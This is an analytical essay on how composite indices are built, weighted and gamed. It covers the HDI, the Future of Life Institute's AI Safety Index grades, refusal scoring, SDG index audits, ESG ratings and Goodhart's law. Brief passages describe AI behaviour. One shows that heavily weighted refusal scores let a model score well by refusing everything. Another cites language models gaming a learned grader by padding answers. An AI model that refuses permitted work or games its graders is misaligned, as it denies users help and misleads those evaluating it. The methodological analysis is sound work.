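Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension would make up less for a low score in another. NYU DRI's blog post *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the change on the principle that the less a country has of something, the more it gains from an improvement.

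Benin's 2023 figures, the worked example in the technical notes, show how the calculation goes.

| Dimension | Benin's figure | Bounds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy of 60.8 years | 20 and 85 | 0.628 |
| Education | 10.4 expected and 3.2 average years of schooling | 0 and 18; 0 and 15 | 0.396 |
| Income | $3,806 per person | $100 and $75,000, in logarithms | 0.550 |

The HDI is the cube root of 0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550, or 0.515. An arithmetic mean would give 0.525. The difference of 0.010 is large compared with the rise in the global HDI in 2025, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts at 0.001.

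UNDP now uses an arithmetic mean within the education dimension. In many developing countries, children now enrol in school in large numbers, but their parents had little schooling. A geometric mean would heavily penalise those countries for low schooling in the past, which they are already overcoming.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the new formula in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income needed to keep the score unchanged if people lived one year less. Ravallion calculated that price for each country and found that the geometric mean had lowered it in all but eight of 169. The price was 51 cents in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised income in Zimbabwe by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by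 a year would therefore have raised the country's score.

The formula shows why. Under the geometric mean, the price of a year is roughly

*y* × ln(*y* / *y*min) / (*L* − *L*min)

where *y* is income per person, *L* is life expectancy, and the minimums are the bottoms of the two scales. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the 2010 minimum of $163, so the logarithm was close to zero and the price almost vanished. Benin in 2023 was much further from the minimum, which UNDP had by then lowered to $100, and the price comes to about $340. An arithmetic mean with the same bounds would make it about $390.

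The geometric mean made a country's weakest dimension matter most, as UNDP intended. In a very poor country, that dimension is often income. Ravallion criticized the reports for never having discussed the trade-offs in the index. Makers of AI scorecards rarely publish the trade-offs in their scorecards either.

### The arithmetic of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains equally. Reviewers grade against absolute standards, so there is no rescaling formula. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain evenly, which the institute does not require, the shares would be as follows.

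| Domain | Indicators | Share of the overall score per indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

With these weights, the five indicators that record whether a company has signed, filed or answered something together count as much as two of the four existential safety indicators. Equal weights for all 37 indicators would be worse, because information sharing would make up 27 per cent of the score and existential safety only 11 per cent.

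Domains with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the ranking. Grades for information sharing run from D- to B+, a spread of 2.6 points, while those for existential safety run only from F to D+, a spread of 1.3, so existential safety separates the best company from the worst by half as much. The institute could even out the domains' influence by rescaling each one to its observed range, but a D+ in existential safety would then become a perfect score, hiding that every company does badly. Absolute grades are better for this domain.

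The grades in the July 2026 report are:

| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Published score | Mean of printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
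| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The last column is lower than the published score for every company because the Future of Life Institute treats the number for each letter as a lower boundary and rounds scores down to it. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost a B- (2.7), but the report prints it as a C+ (2.3). Z.ai's domain letters are also evidence of rounding down. If the institute rounded domain scores to the nearest letter, Z.ai's could not average more than about 0.82, but its published score is 0.88.

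Rounding scores down to letter grades distorts them most at the bottom of the scale, where the step from F to D- is 0.7. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letters as each other in five domains, but in the sixth, governance, Alibaba Cloud has a D- and Z.ai an F. Anyone working from the letters would put Alibaba Cloud ahead, yet Z.ai's published overall score is 0.01 higher. The letters and the scores can be consistent, because the F may stand for 0.69 and the D- for 0.70, and Z.ai may score slightly higher in the other domains.

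Letter grades can also exaggerate a change. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, and the report marks the fall with an arrow, although the score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, from the 2.08 that the Future of Life Institute gave it in December to 2.01, but it kept its C and got no arrow.

The report also has a smaller inconsistency. According to its text, no company scores above a C- on existential safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The figures are also harder to check because the institute's web page gives values only for A, B, C, D and F, with no plus or minus grades. Publishing the domain scores to two decimal places would solve most of these problems without revealing individual reviewers' grades, which the institute keeps confidential.

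### How disclosure offsets extreme risk

Because the AI Safety Index uses an arithmetic mean, a company can offset a low grade in any domain with a high grade in another. Anthropic has a D+ on existential safety and a B+ on information sharing, which average to a C+. If a company's existential safety grade fell from D+ to F, it could keep the same overall score by raising its information sharing grade from D to C+, since both changes are 1.3 points. It might do this by signing some commitments and publishing more documents while giving up any plan it had for controlling very powerful systems.

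Other ways of combining the printed letters give very different results.

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 (D+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 (D) |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0 | 0 (F) |
| The other five | 0.12 to 0.68 | 0 | 0 (F) |

Under the minimum rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, and existential safety alone decides the grades of the top three. The rule also gives Meta the same grade as Mistral, although Meta does better in every domain except existential safety, where both have an F. The geometric mean barely changes the top three and gives the other six companies zero. This is partly because the scale counts an F as 0, although an F covers anything from 0 to just under 0.7. If the institute counted an F as 0.3, for example, none of the six would score zero.

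### Refusal scores and harmonic means

People who build test-based scorecards face the same choice on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis averages a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight because the harms involved are so serious.

The amount of extra weight given to refusals matters. Suppose that refusals of harmful requests counted for two thirds of an arithmetic mean, and answers to harmless ones for the rest. A model that refused everything would score 100 on refusals and 0 on answers, or 67 overall, the same as a model that refused 70 per cent of harmful requests and answered 60 per cent of harmless ones. If refusals counted for nine tenths, the model that refused everything would score 90. A heavy weight on refusals therefore lets a model score well by refusing everything, which the second measure is meant to prevent.

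A harmonic mean avoids this. For two scores, it is twice their product divided by their sum, so it is zero if either score is zero. The model that refused everything would get 0, and the other would get about 65. HiveTrace uses harmonic means on its leaderboard of guardrails, the filters that check an AI model's inputs and outputs. It combines the share of safe content a filter lets through with the share of harmful content it catches. It then takes another harmonic mean across related data sets, so a filter can't make up for failing a hard test by passing several easy ones.

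### Penalties in the Global Index on Responsible AI

In the Global Index on Responsible AI, Adeleke and colleagues score each of five dimensions by weighting policy at 60 per cent, civil society at 10 per cent and background conditions at 30 per cent. They take the plain average of the five as the raw score, then multiply it by a penalty if the researchers have documented government uses of AI that pose unacceptable risks, such as social scoring or discriminatory public services.

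| Documented cases | Multiplier | A raw score of 50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 48 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 46.5 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 45.5 |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 45 |

The penalty affects 35 of the 135 countries. The team applies it last so that readers can see it separately and good results elsewhere can't fully cancel it. This is clearer than adding misuse as a 38th ordinary indicator, which would hide it in an average.

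The penalty is still mild. A country with a raw score of 60 and four documented cases ends up with 54, ahead of a country with a raw score of 50 and none. The first case adds four percentage points to the penalty, falling to one for the fourth and nothing after that, so the score gives a government with four cases no reason to avoid a fifth. The researchers also depend on public evidence, which Adeleke and colleagues admit is scarcer where civil society is weak. A government that silences its critics may therefore escape a penalty that a more open one receives.

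Some weights in the index are less visible than the 60, 10 and 30. The team scores each of its 17 policy indicators out of 22 points. A government can earn up to 12 points for the type of document it has adopted, such as a law or a guideline, and up to six for its initiatives. It can earn at most one point in total for having a body to carry out the policy, a plan, a budget and monitoring. About a third of a country's overall score can therefore depend on the type of its documents. Yet Adams and colleagues report as one of their main findings that only 55 per cent of active frameworks show evidence of implementation. A scorecard built around that concern should give implementation more points.

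### When to use a floor

Letting a high score on one indicator offset a low score on another is harmless when both measure the same thing. For example, the AI Safety Index uses several benchmarks of how models respond to harmful requests. If a model does unusually badly on one because of a quirk in that benchmark's questions, a good result on another should make up for it, whereas grading by the lowest score would let the quirk determine the model's grade.

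Letting high scores make up for low ones is dangerous when safety depends on several things all working. To keep a dangerous model from causing harm, a company may need tests that detect the danger, managers who will stop the release, and security that prevents theft. Suppose these work with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 at one company, and 0.6 each at another. The first company has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.63 against 0.60. But if the three are independent, the chance that all of them work is 8 per cent at the first company and 22 per cent at the second. A geometric mean or a minimum would correctly rank the second company higher.

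The four domains most relevant to extreme risk (risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and governance) are closer to this second case. Good disclosure helps outsiders spot a problem, but it can't replace a plan for controlling a very powerful system. Still, grading each company strictly by its lowest domain score would be too blunt for the AI Safety Index. Six companies would share an F and gain nothing by improving any other domain, and one harsh reviewer could decide a company's overall grade.

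A better compromise would be for the institute to keep its arithmetic mean but cap each company's overall score at one grade point above its existential safety grade. Based on the July letters, Anthropic would fall from 2.66 to 2.3, Google DeepMind from 2.01 to 2.0 and Meta from 1.32 to 1.0. OpenAI, at 2.28, would stay just under its cap, and the other five companies are already below theirs. The order would stay the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would shrink from 0.38 to 0.02, and Anthropic could not raise its score again by publishing more. The exact capped scores could be a little higher, because the printed letters understate the domain scores.

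Someone who thinks existential risk is remote would reasonably object to this cap, since it gives one domain a power that no other has. But the current formula also involves a judgment, because it treats a point of disclosure as worth exactly as much as a point of existential safety. Scorecard makers should state such trade-offs openly, announce any cap before grading starts, and print the uncapped score beside the capped one.

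## Testing whether a ranking holds under other choices

Building a composite index requires choosing indicators, a rule for missing data, weights and a formula, and a reasonable critic could make each choice differently. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing the scores under those other choices to see how much the results change. A country that stays near the top in every version probably deserves its high rank, but if a country drops 40 places when the formula changes, its original rank may be due to the formula.

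### How the test works

1. The analyst lists every choice that critics could reasonably dispute, with one or more alternatives for each.
2. A computer picks an option for every choice at random, rebuilds the whole index and records each subject's rank.
3. The computer repeats this thousands of times.
4. The analyst reports each subject's middle rank and the range that contains, say, 90 per cent of its ranks.
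5. The analyst fixes one choice at a time and checks how far the ranges narrow, to find out which choices matter most.

Statisticians often call the first four steps "uncertainty analysis" and only the fifth "sensitivity analysis." Adams and colleagues report the two separately for the Global Index on Responsible AI.

The computer has to vary the choices together because they can interact. Suppose company A scores 9 and 4.2 in two domains, and company B scores 6 in both. B's overall score is 6 under any weights and either mean.

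| Weights | Mean | Company A | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Arithmetic | 6.60 | A |
| 45 and 55 | Arithmetic | 6.36 | A |
| 50 and 50 | Geometric | 6.15 | A |
| 45 and 55 | Geometric | 5.92 | B |

An analyst who changed only the weights, or only the mean, would conclude that A's lead was safe.

The ranges also depend on which alternatives the analyst lists in the first step. Alternatives close to the original choices produce narrow ranges, and the ranges leave out the effect of any choice not listed. A 90 per cent range therefore does not mean there is a 90 per cent chance that the country's "true" rank lies inside it.

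### The audit of the SDG Index

SDSN invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to audit the 2019 SDG Index, which ranked 162 countries on 85 indicators. Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker (2019), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards*, rebuilt the index 4,000 times while varying three choices. They either used all the indicators or left out those they considered statistically problematic. They combined the 17 Goals with either an arithmetic or a geometric mean. They also randomly varied each Goal's weight by up to 25 per cent, from the usual 5.9 per cent of the total to between about 4.4 and 7.4 per cent.

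The 90 per cent range was 13 places wide on average. About 40 per cent of countries had a range of ten places or fewer, and 14 per cent had a range wider than 20. The range was 57 places for Singapore and 49 for Bosnia and Herzegovina, probably because their scores are very uneven across the Goals. Ranges were widest for countries in the middle of the table. Switching to the geometric mean and changing nothing else moved the average country about four places, but it moved Bosnia 27 and Singapore 26.

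Papadimitriou and her co-authors found the ranks robust enough to support meaningful conclusions. They consider a difference of ten or more places meaningful, but not a difference of two or three. Ten places is a lenient threshold, because two countries that far apart have overlapping ranges if each has a range of 13. Counting how often one country ranks above the other across the 4,000 versions would be a better test than any fixed number of places.

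The audit also left some choices untested. Goal 10, on inequality, had a single indicator in 2019, and Singapore had no data for it, so SDSN gave Singapore the average for its region. The auditors didn't vary that rule, or the best and worst bounds of each indicator's scale, so Singapore's range of 57 places may still be too narrow. The Joint Research Centre (2023) has since judged the SDG Gender Index similarly favourably, finding that its ranks held up under different weights and some changes of method.

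### Why different makers disagree about the same countries

An audit normally uses one maker's data, so it can't show how the ranking would change with another maker's indicators. Miola and Schiltz (2019), in *Measuring sustainable development goals performance*, tested this on the 28 countries then in the European Union. For each Goal, they compared the SDG Index, which has 88 indicators, with four rankings built from data published by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Two of these rankings used all 145 Eurostat indicators, and two used only the 85 for which the researchers could find a target. The methods also differed, and included a plain average, the distance from a target, and a projection of current trends to 2030.

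Changing the indicators usually changed the order more than changing the method did. For climate action and for life on land, the ranking from 145 indicators was negatively correlated with the ranking from 85 of the same indicators. Only three of the 11 Eurostat indicators for climate action had a measurable target. Slovakia and Luxembourg moved 15 to 20 places out of 28, while Italy and Portugal barely moved. Miola and Schiltz overstate their results when they conclude that a country's position depends "almost entirely" on the method and indicators, since they also report that most rankings were consistent across methods and Goals.

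Four people who have worked on the SDG Index later compared it with three other assessments of EU countries (Lafortune, Fuller and colleagues, 2020, *How Is Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals Measured?*). The table gives the main differences they list. ASviS is an Italian alliance that promotes the SDGs.

| Maker | Indicators | What it assesses | Targets set in advance | Years covered |
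|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDSN | 113 | Current level and trend | Yes | 2015–2018 |
| OECD | 132 | Current level and trend | Yes | 2005–2017 |
| Eurostat | 99 | Trend only | Partly | 2003–2018 and 2013–2018 |
| ASviS | 77 | Trend only | No | 2010–2017 |

In the study's two sets of correlations, the OECD's results were almost uncorrelated with SDSN's (0.06 and 0.07). Eurostat's and ASviS's results correlated with each other at 0.91 and 0.95, which is unsurprising because ASviS takes its indicators from Eurostat and both assess only trends.

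A country whose health care is very good but has stopped improving will score well on level and badly on trend. A trend measured over a long period can also hide a recent reversal. SDSN counts some of the damage that a country causes abroad, such as fatal accidents among workers who make its imports, which lowers the scores of rich importers. The UN uses the official indicators and assesses progress for the world and its regions, so its results don't match any of the four.

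The OECD also uses a different unit of measurement. According to Miola and Schiltz, it divides a country's distance from a target by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries' results scatter. A five-point shortfall becomes a distance of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 20 points and 2.5 if it is two points, so the second counts ten times as much when the OECD averages the distances. SDSN's fixed bounds don't have this effect, so the two organisations could disagree even with identical data.

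### What ratings of companies' social record suggest

The closest corporate parallel to AI safety scorecards is the ESG rating, which scores companies on their environmental, social and governance record for investors. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ratings and 0.30 for governance ratings. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, but those agencies all try to estimate the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default.

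To find out where the disagreement came from, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, worked out how each agency combined them, and split the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
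| Weights | Both cover lobbying, but one gives it more weight | 6% |

The split depends partly on how the study sorted the indicators, but an alternative set of categories and a repeat with 2017 data gave consistent results. The study also found a rater effect, in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in the others. This effect accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category.

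In a sensitivity analysis, analysts test the weights first because they are the easiest thing to vary. But if AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, a ranking can hold under thousands of random weights and still change completely when somebody else collects the evidence.

Making every agency use the same method to end the disagreement would be a mistake. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standard ratings would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research into better ones. They find that the existing ratings contain useful information despite the noise, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. Readers can similarly learn more from several independent AI scorecards than from one agreed version.

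### Two companies on three AI scorecards

Google DeepMind and Meta are a useful test because the scorecards disagree about them.

| Scorecard | Subject | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Text of the safety framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch | Actions against catastrophic risk | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | Six domains | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks domain | Safety framework | C | C- |

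Stelling and colleagues, who produced the SaferAI scores, attribute the difference to scope, since they scored only the frameworks. Meta's framework describes risk scenarios and monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch covered much more than the frameworks. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 per cent for planning for dangerous capabilities and 13 per cent for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta zero for both.

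The AI Safety Index allows a rough estimate of how much scope matters. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 in the overall average equals a total of about 4.1 points across the six domains. The safety framework grades, C and C-, can be at most 0.6 points apart, because the Future of Life Institute rounds down to the nearest letter. At least 85 per cent of the lead therefore comes from the other five domains, which SaferAI's scores largely leave out.

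Scope doesn't fully explain why the two rankings differ. On safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's structure and evidence, yet its reviewers put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. They may have judged the same text differently, which would be a disagreement about measurement. They may also have read newer versions than SaferAI did, since both companies revised their frameworks before the institute's cut-off in June 2026. SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, so the order in its earlier paper may be out of date.

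Meta's lead over Google DeepMind on the SaferAI scorecard is also fragile, and SaferAI in effect found the two frameworks equally weak. Each of the four areas counts for a quarter of the total. Meta leads by one point in identifying risks, six in analysing them and three in governing them, but trails by seven in treating them. Google DeepMind would move ahead if risk treatment counted for about a third and the other areas shared the rest equally. It would also move ahead if a few criteria were judged differently, since steps in the middle of SaferAI's scale are 25 points apart, and moving one criterion of average weight by one step changes the total by about 0.4 points.

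Changing the domain weights could not put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index, because Google DeepMind has a higher letter grade in all six domains.

### Sensitivity tests of AI scorecards

No maker of a safety scorecard for AI companies appears to have published a sensitivity analysis. The published methods of the Future of Life Institute and of Stelling and colleagues don't include one. Nobody outside the institute knows how much its seven reviewers disagree.

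Outsiders can run part of the test with the letter grades from July 2026. The top four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) stay in the same order whichever one of the six domains is left out, but the lower places can change. Without the current harms domain, xAI moves from seventh to fifth, ahead of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and DeepSeek and Mistral tie for last. If current harms counted for roughly 40 per cent of the total, Alibaba Cloud would pass Meta.

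Anthropic's first place is harder to shift. The institute reports that OpenAI leads on risk assessment, though both companies have a C+ in that domain. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first, even with the largest lead that rounding allows.

The reviewers themselves may be the largest source of uncertainty, if the ESG results are a guide. If four reviewers graded Google DeepMind in every domain and one were replaced by someone who graded it a full letter higher throughout, its overall score would rise by 0.25, almost closing the 0.27 gap to OpenAI. The institute could recalculate the scores leaving out one reviewer at a time, then publish each company's highest and lowest results without identifying any reviewer. Wang and colleagues could publish the ranking that each of their two scorers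 first produced.

Makers of other AI indices have begun to run such tests. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems become sentient. Its researchers moved the two heaviest weights up and down by five percentage points, and the new rankings correlated with the original at above 0.99. Switching to a geometric mean moved countries by an average of 1.13 places. They still advise readers to treat the order within a tier as only indicative. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well people can govern robots and similar agents, recommends publishing the ranking under at least three sets of weights and flagging every reversal, a simpler test that a small non-profit could run in a spreadsheet in an afternoon.

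The choice of test questions also affects the results of test-based scorecards. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ran ten safety evaluations on each model. The best and worst average scores were 34 points apart, but no model was significantly better or worse than the others after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They expect a larger set of evaluations to confirm that real differences exist. This is plausible, but until someone runs it, the data don't support ranking the models from 1 to 20.

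Averages can also hide disagreement between tests. *DeepSight* (2026) ranked 14 models by their average score on nine kinds of severe risk. The first and last models were about 13 points apart. No model led on all nine risks, so part of the order depends on weighting them equally.

### Ranking, bands, dashboard or pass mark

| Format | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Large groups with clear gaps between scores | A gap of 0.01 and a gap of 0.7 both count as one place |
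| Bands | Small groups or close scores | A tiny change can move a company across a cut-off |
| Dashboard with no total | Readers with different priorities | Companies can advertise their best column |
| Pass or fail | Buyers and regulators who have to decide | Someone has to justify the pass mark |

The best argument for a ranking is that people notice it. Fortune (2025) covered the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index by listing all eight companies in order and highlighting the Ds and Fs on existential safety. It might not have run the article without the grades. *Behind the numbers*, an audit of the SDG Index, argues that an index can give a broad overview and start a public debate. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that AI companies often respond to public assessment, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A company is more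 likely to worry about coming last than about scoring 8 per cent on an unfamiliar scale.

Numerical scores can look more precise than they are. The AI Safety Index ranks Z.ai one place above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01 points, a difference no panel of seven people can measure. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't feel great about his numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he also defended the numbers as much better than nothing. A reader of the post asked what a score of 100, 50 or 37 per cent would mean. A percentage of an ideal that nobody has fully described is hard to interpret, even if the order of the companies is right.

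Scorecard makers sometimes have good reason not to rank at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives ten models a composite safety score but does not emphasise their order, because the score mixes tests of behaviour with measures of disclosure. It also estimates 13 of the 70 values behind the score.

Bands remove distinctions that the evidence can't support, but only if the makers put the cut-offs in sensible places. The institute's letter grades are a form of band, and OpenAI lost a grade over a fall of 0.03. A better rule is to use a sensitivity analysis and draw a line between two neighbours only when one beats the other in nearly every version. On the July 2026 letters, this rule would separate Google DeepMind from Meta and put Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI in one band. The rule can be hard to apply when A is too close to B to separate and B is too close to C, but A clearly beats C. The makers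 then have to accept a wide band or publish the ranges instead.

A dashboard avoids the argument over weights. The OECD's *Measuring Distance to the SDG Targets 2019* (2019) presents countries' strengths and weaknesses across the Goals so that governments can set their own priorities. Papadimitriou and her co-authors also wanted SDSN to draw more of its conclusions from individual Goals. For every Goal, at least 56 per cent of countries ranked more than ten places away from their overall position. Countries with high overall scores tended to do badly on responsible consumption, whose correlation with the index was -0.68. Social Watch, a network of civil society groups, uses the same finding to argue against having a single number, because the top five countries were near the bottom on both consumption and climate. But someone who wants to know which of nine companies is the most careful will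 add up the columns anyway, probably with less thought about the weights than the scorecard's makers would have given them.

A pass mark shows whether a company is good enough rather than how it ranks, and its results can be very robust. If passing the AI Safety Index required at least a C in every domain, all nine companies would fail under any weights, because none has more than a D+ on existential safety. Buyers and regulators could act on that result more easily than on a rank. But a pass mark that everyone fails gives companies little credit for progress, so it should be reported with the domain grades.

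For nine companies, grouping them into bands, with a full dashboard and a published range for each score, would suit the evidence better than a numbered list. Most headlines would still hold. In July 2026 the institute could have announced that Meta had overtaken xAI, since Meta's letter grades match or beat xAI's in every domain, but not that xAI finished seventh, because xAI finished fifth under a slightly different set of domains.

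## Recognising when an indicator has been gamed

A sensitivity analysis takes the underlying figures as given. If a country has inflated its vaccination rate, every version of the index will contain the inflated rate. To spot gaming, a reader has to look at how people produced the figures.

People can game an indicator by changing its definition, shifting effort to whatever it counts, altering the data at the source, or pressuring the people who compile the index.

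### Variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, only some of which involve gaming. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise the four variants.

In the regressional variant, the measure is merely imperfect. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose that a score is true quality plus random error, and that both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the quality of a subject with score *s* is then

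*average* + (*s* − *average*) × *V*q / (*V*q + *V*e)

where *V*q is the variance of quality and *V*e the variance of the error. If the average is 50 and the variances are equal, a score of 70 suggests a quality of only 60. A top scorer that later disappoints is therefore not evidence of gaming, since luck probably helped it to the top.

In the extremal variant, the measure works in its usual range and fails outside it. On the telephone helpline described earlier, staff who average four minutes a call may well be better than those who average six, but someone who averages 20 seconds is hanging up on callers.

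The causal variant arises when the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training language models against an automated grader, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

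In the adversarial variant, somebody deliberately manipulates the measure. Most false reporting and political pressure is of this kind, while shifting effort to what the indicator counts is usually a causal or extremal failure. Redefinition fits the scheme less well because it changes the measure itself.

How much damage gaming does depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. If no government can overstate its score by more than two or three points, the top of a ranking will still contain mostly good performers, but if a few can overstate theirs by 50,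 those few will fill the top places.

### Changing the definition

The Millennium Development Goals included a target to halve the share of people without sustainable access to safe drinking water. Few countries could test water quality nationwide, so WHO and UNICEF counted people who used an "improved" source, such as a piped supply, a borehole or a protected well. In 2012 they announced that the world had met the target in 2010, five years early, but acknowledged that some improved sources were not safe.

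The SDG indicator is stricter, requiring water that is available at home when people need it and free of contamination. In 2015, about 660 million people lacked access by the old measure and about 2.1 billion by the new one. The early success was real in that many more people had pipes and wells, but it fell short of what the target described.

That definition was loose from the start, whereas the definition of a slum changed partway through. The UN classed an urban household as living in a slum if it lacked, for instance, durable housing or decent sanitation. Its estimates for 1990 and 2001 counted every household with a pit latrine as a slum household, but its estimate for 2005 counted only a proportion of them. The reported share of people in slums fell, mostly because of this change, and it fell especially in sub-Saharan Africa, where pit latrines are common. The UN had a good reason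 for the change, since some pit latrines are adequate, and disclosed it in a note, but anyone who looked only at the chart would have mistaken the whole fall for progress.

A poorly defined indicator can also misdirect money. *SDGs and Urban Sanitation in sub Saharan Africa* argues that the MDG measure of urban sanitation, and the version proposed for the SDGs, did not measure progress accurately, and that the measure steered funds away from investments with high benefits relative to cost and towards approaches that fail a cost-benefit test.

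AI companies can do something similar with their own safety frameworks. xAI dropped the capability thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, so the model no longer exceeded any.

### Moving effort to what counts

The MDG for education was for every child to complete primary school. Its indicators covered enrolment, reaching the last grade, and literacy among young adults, but none measured what pupils were learning.

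Such a list can miss cases like India's. Pratham, an Indian non-profit, tests rural children in a household survey. In 2010 it found that more than 96 per cent of rural children aged 6 to 14 were in school, and about 54 per cent of fifth-graders could read a second-grade text. Two years later enrolment was still above 96 per cent, but the share of fifth-graders who could read the text had fallen to about 47 per cent.

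Rising enrolment can't explain the fall, because enrolment hardly changed. Part of the fall may come from a law that took effect in 2010 and stopped schools from making weak pupils repeat a year, so weaker readers reached the fifth grade sooner. The same law set standards for buildings and class sizes but not for learning. A minister who judged the schools by enrolment would have been satisfied, without anyone having to falsify anything. The SDGs now include an indicator for the share of pupils who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics.

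Learning doesn't always get worse when enrolment rises, though. Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in January 2003, and donors hailed this as a major step towards the MDG, according to Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2011). The economist Isaac Mbiti found only minimal declines in test scores (University of Virginia Batten School, *A culture of mistrust*), although newspapers had predicted that crowded classrooms would ruin standards.

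Aid can also displace other work towards the same goal. Gavi, an international alliance, pays for vaccines in poor countries and withdraws its support once a country's income passes a threshold. *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates* (Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues, 2014) compared countries on either side of that threshold. Gavi's aid displaced other immunisation work and did not raise vaccination rates for diseases covered by cheap, existing vaccines. The effects on some newer, more expensive vaccines looked large but were statistically fragile. A donor who counted only the doses it had paid for would have seen a success with both kinds of vaccine. These results apply to middle-income countries near the threshold, and the poorest countries may differ.

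### Shaping the data at the source

Kenya's official figures showed a surge in pupils after 2003, but household surveys did not show one in government schools. This discrepancy prompted the study *Why Did Abolishing Fees not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* Test scores may have held up partly because there were fewer new pupils than the official figures suggested.

Sandefur and Glassman's *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2015) looked for the same pattern across Africa by comparing official figures with independent household surveys. For enrolment, it used 46 surveys from 21 African countries, according to the Center for Global Development's summary, *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*. Enrolment grew by 3.1 percentage points more in the official figures than in the surveys, or about a third more. Data from outside Africa had no such bias.

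In this case schools misled their own governments, and the timing suggests they did so for money. When parents' fees paid for a school, its head had little to gain from inventing pupils. Once governments abolished fees and paid schools a grant for each pupil, every extra name on the register brought in money. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 points before countries abolished fees and grew by roughly ten points afterwards.

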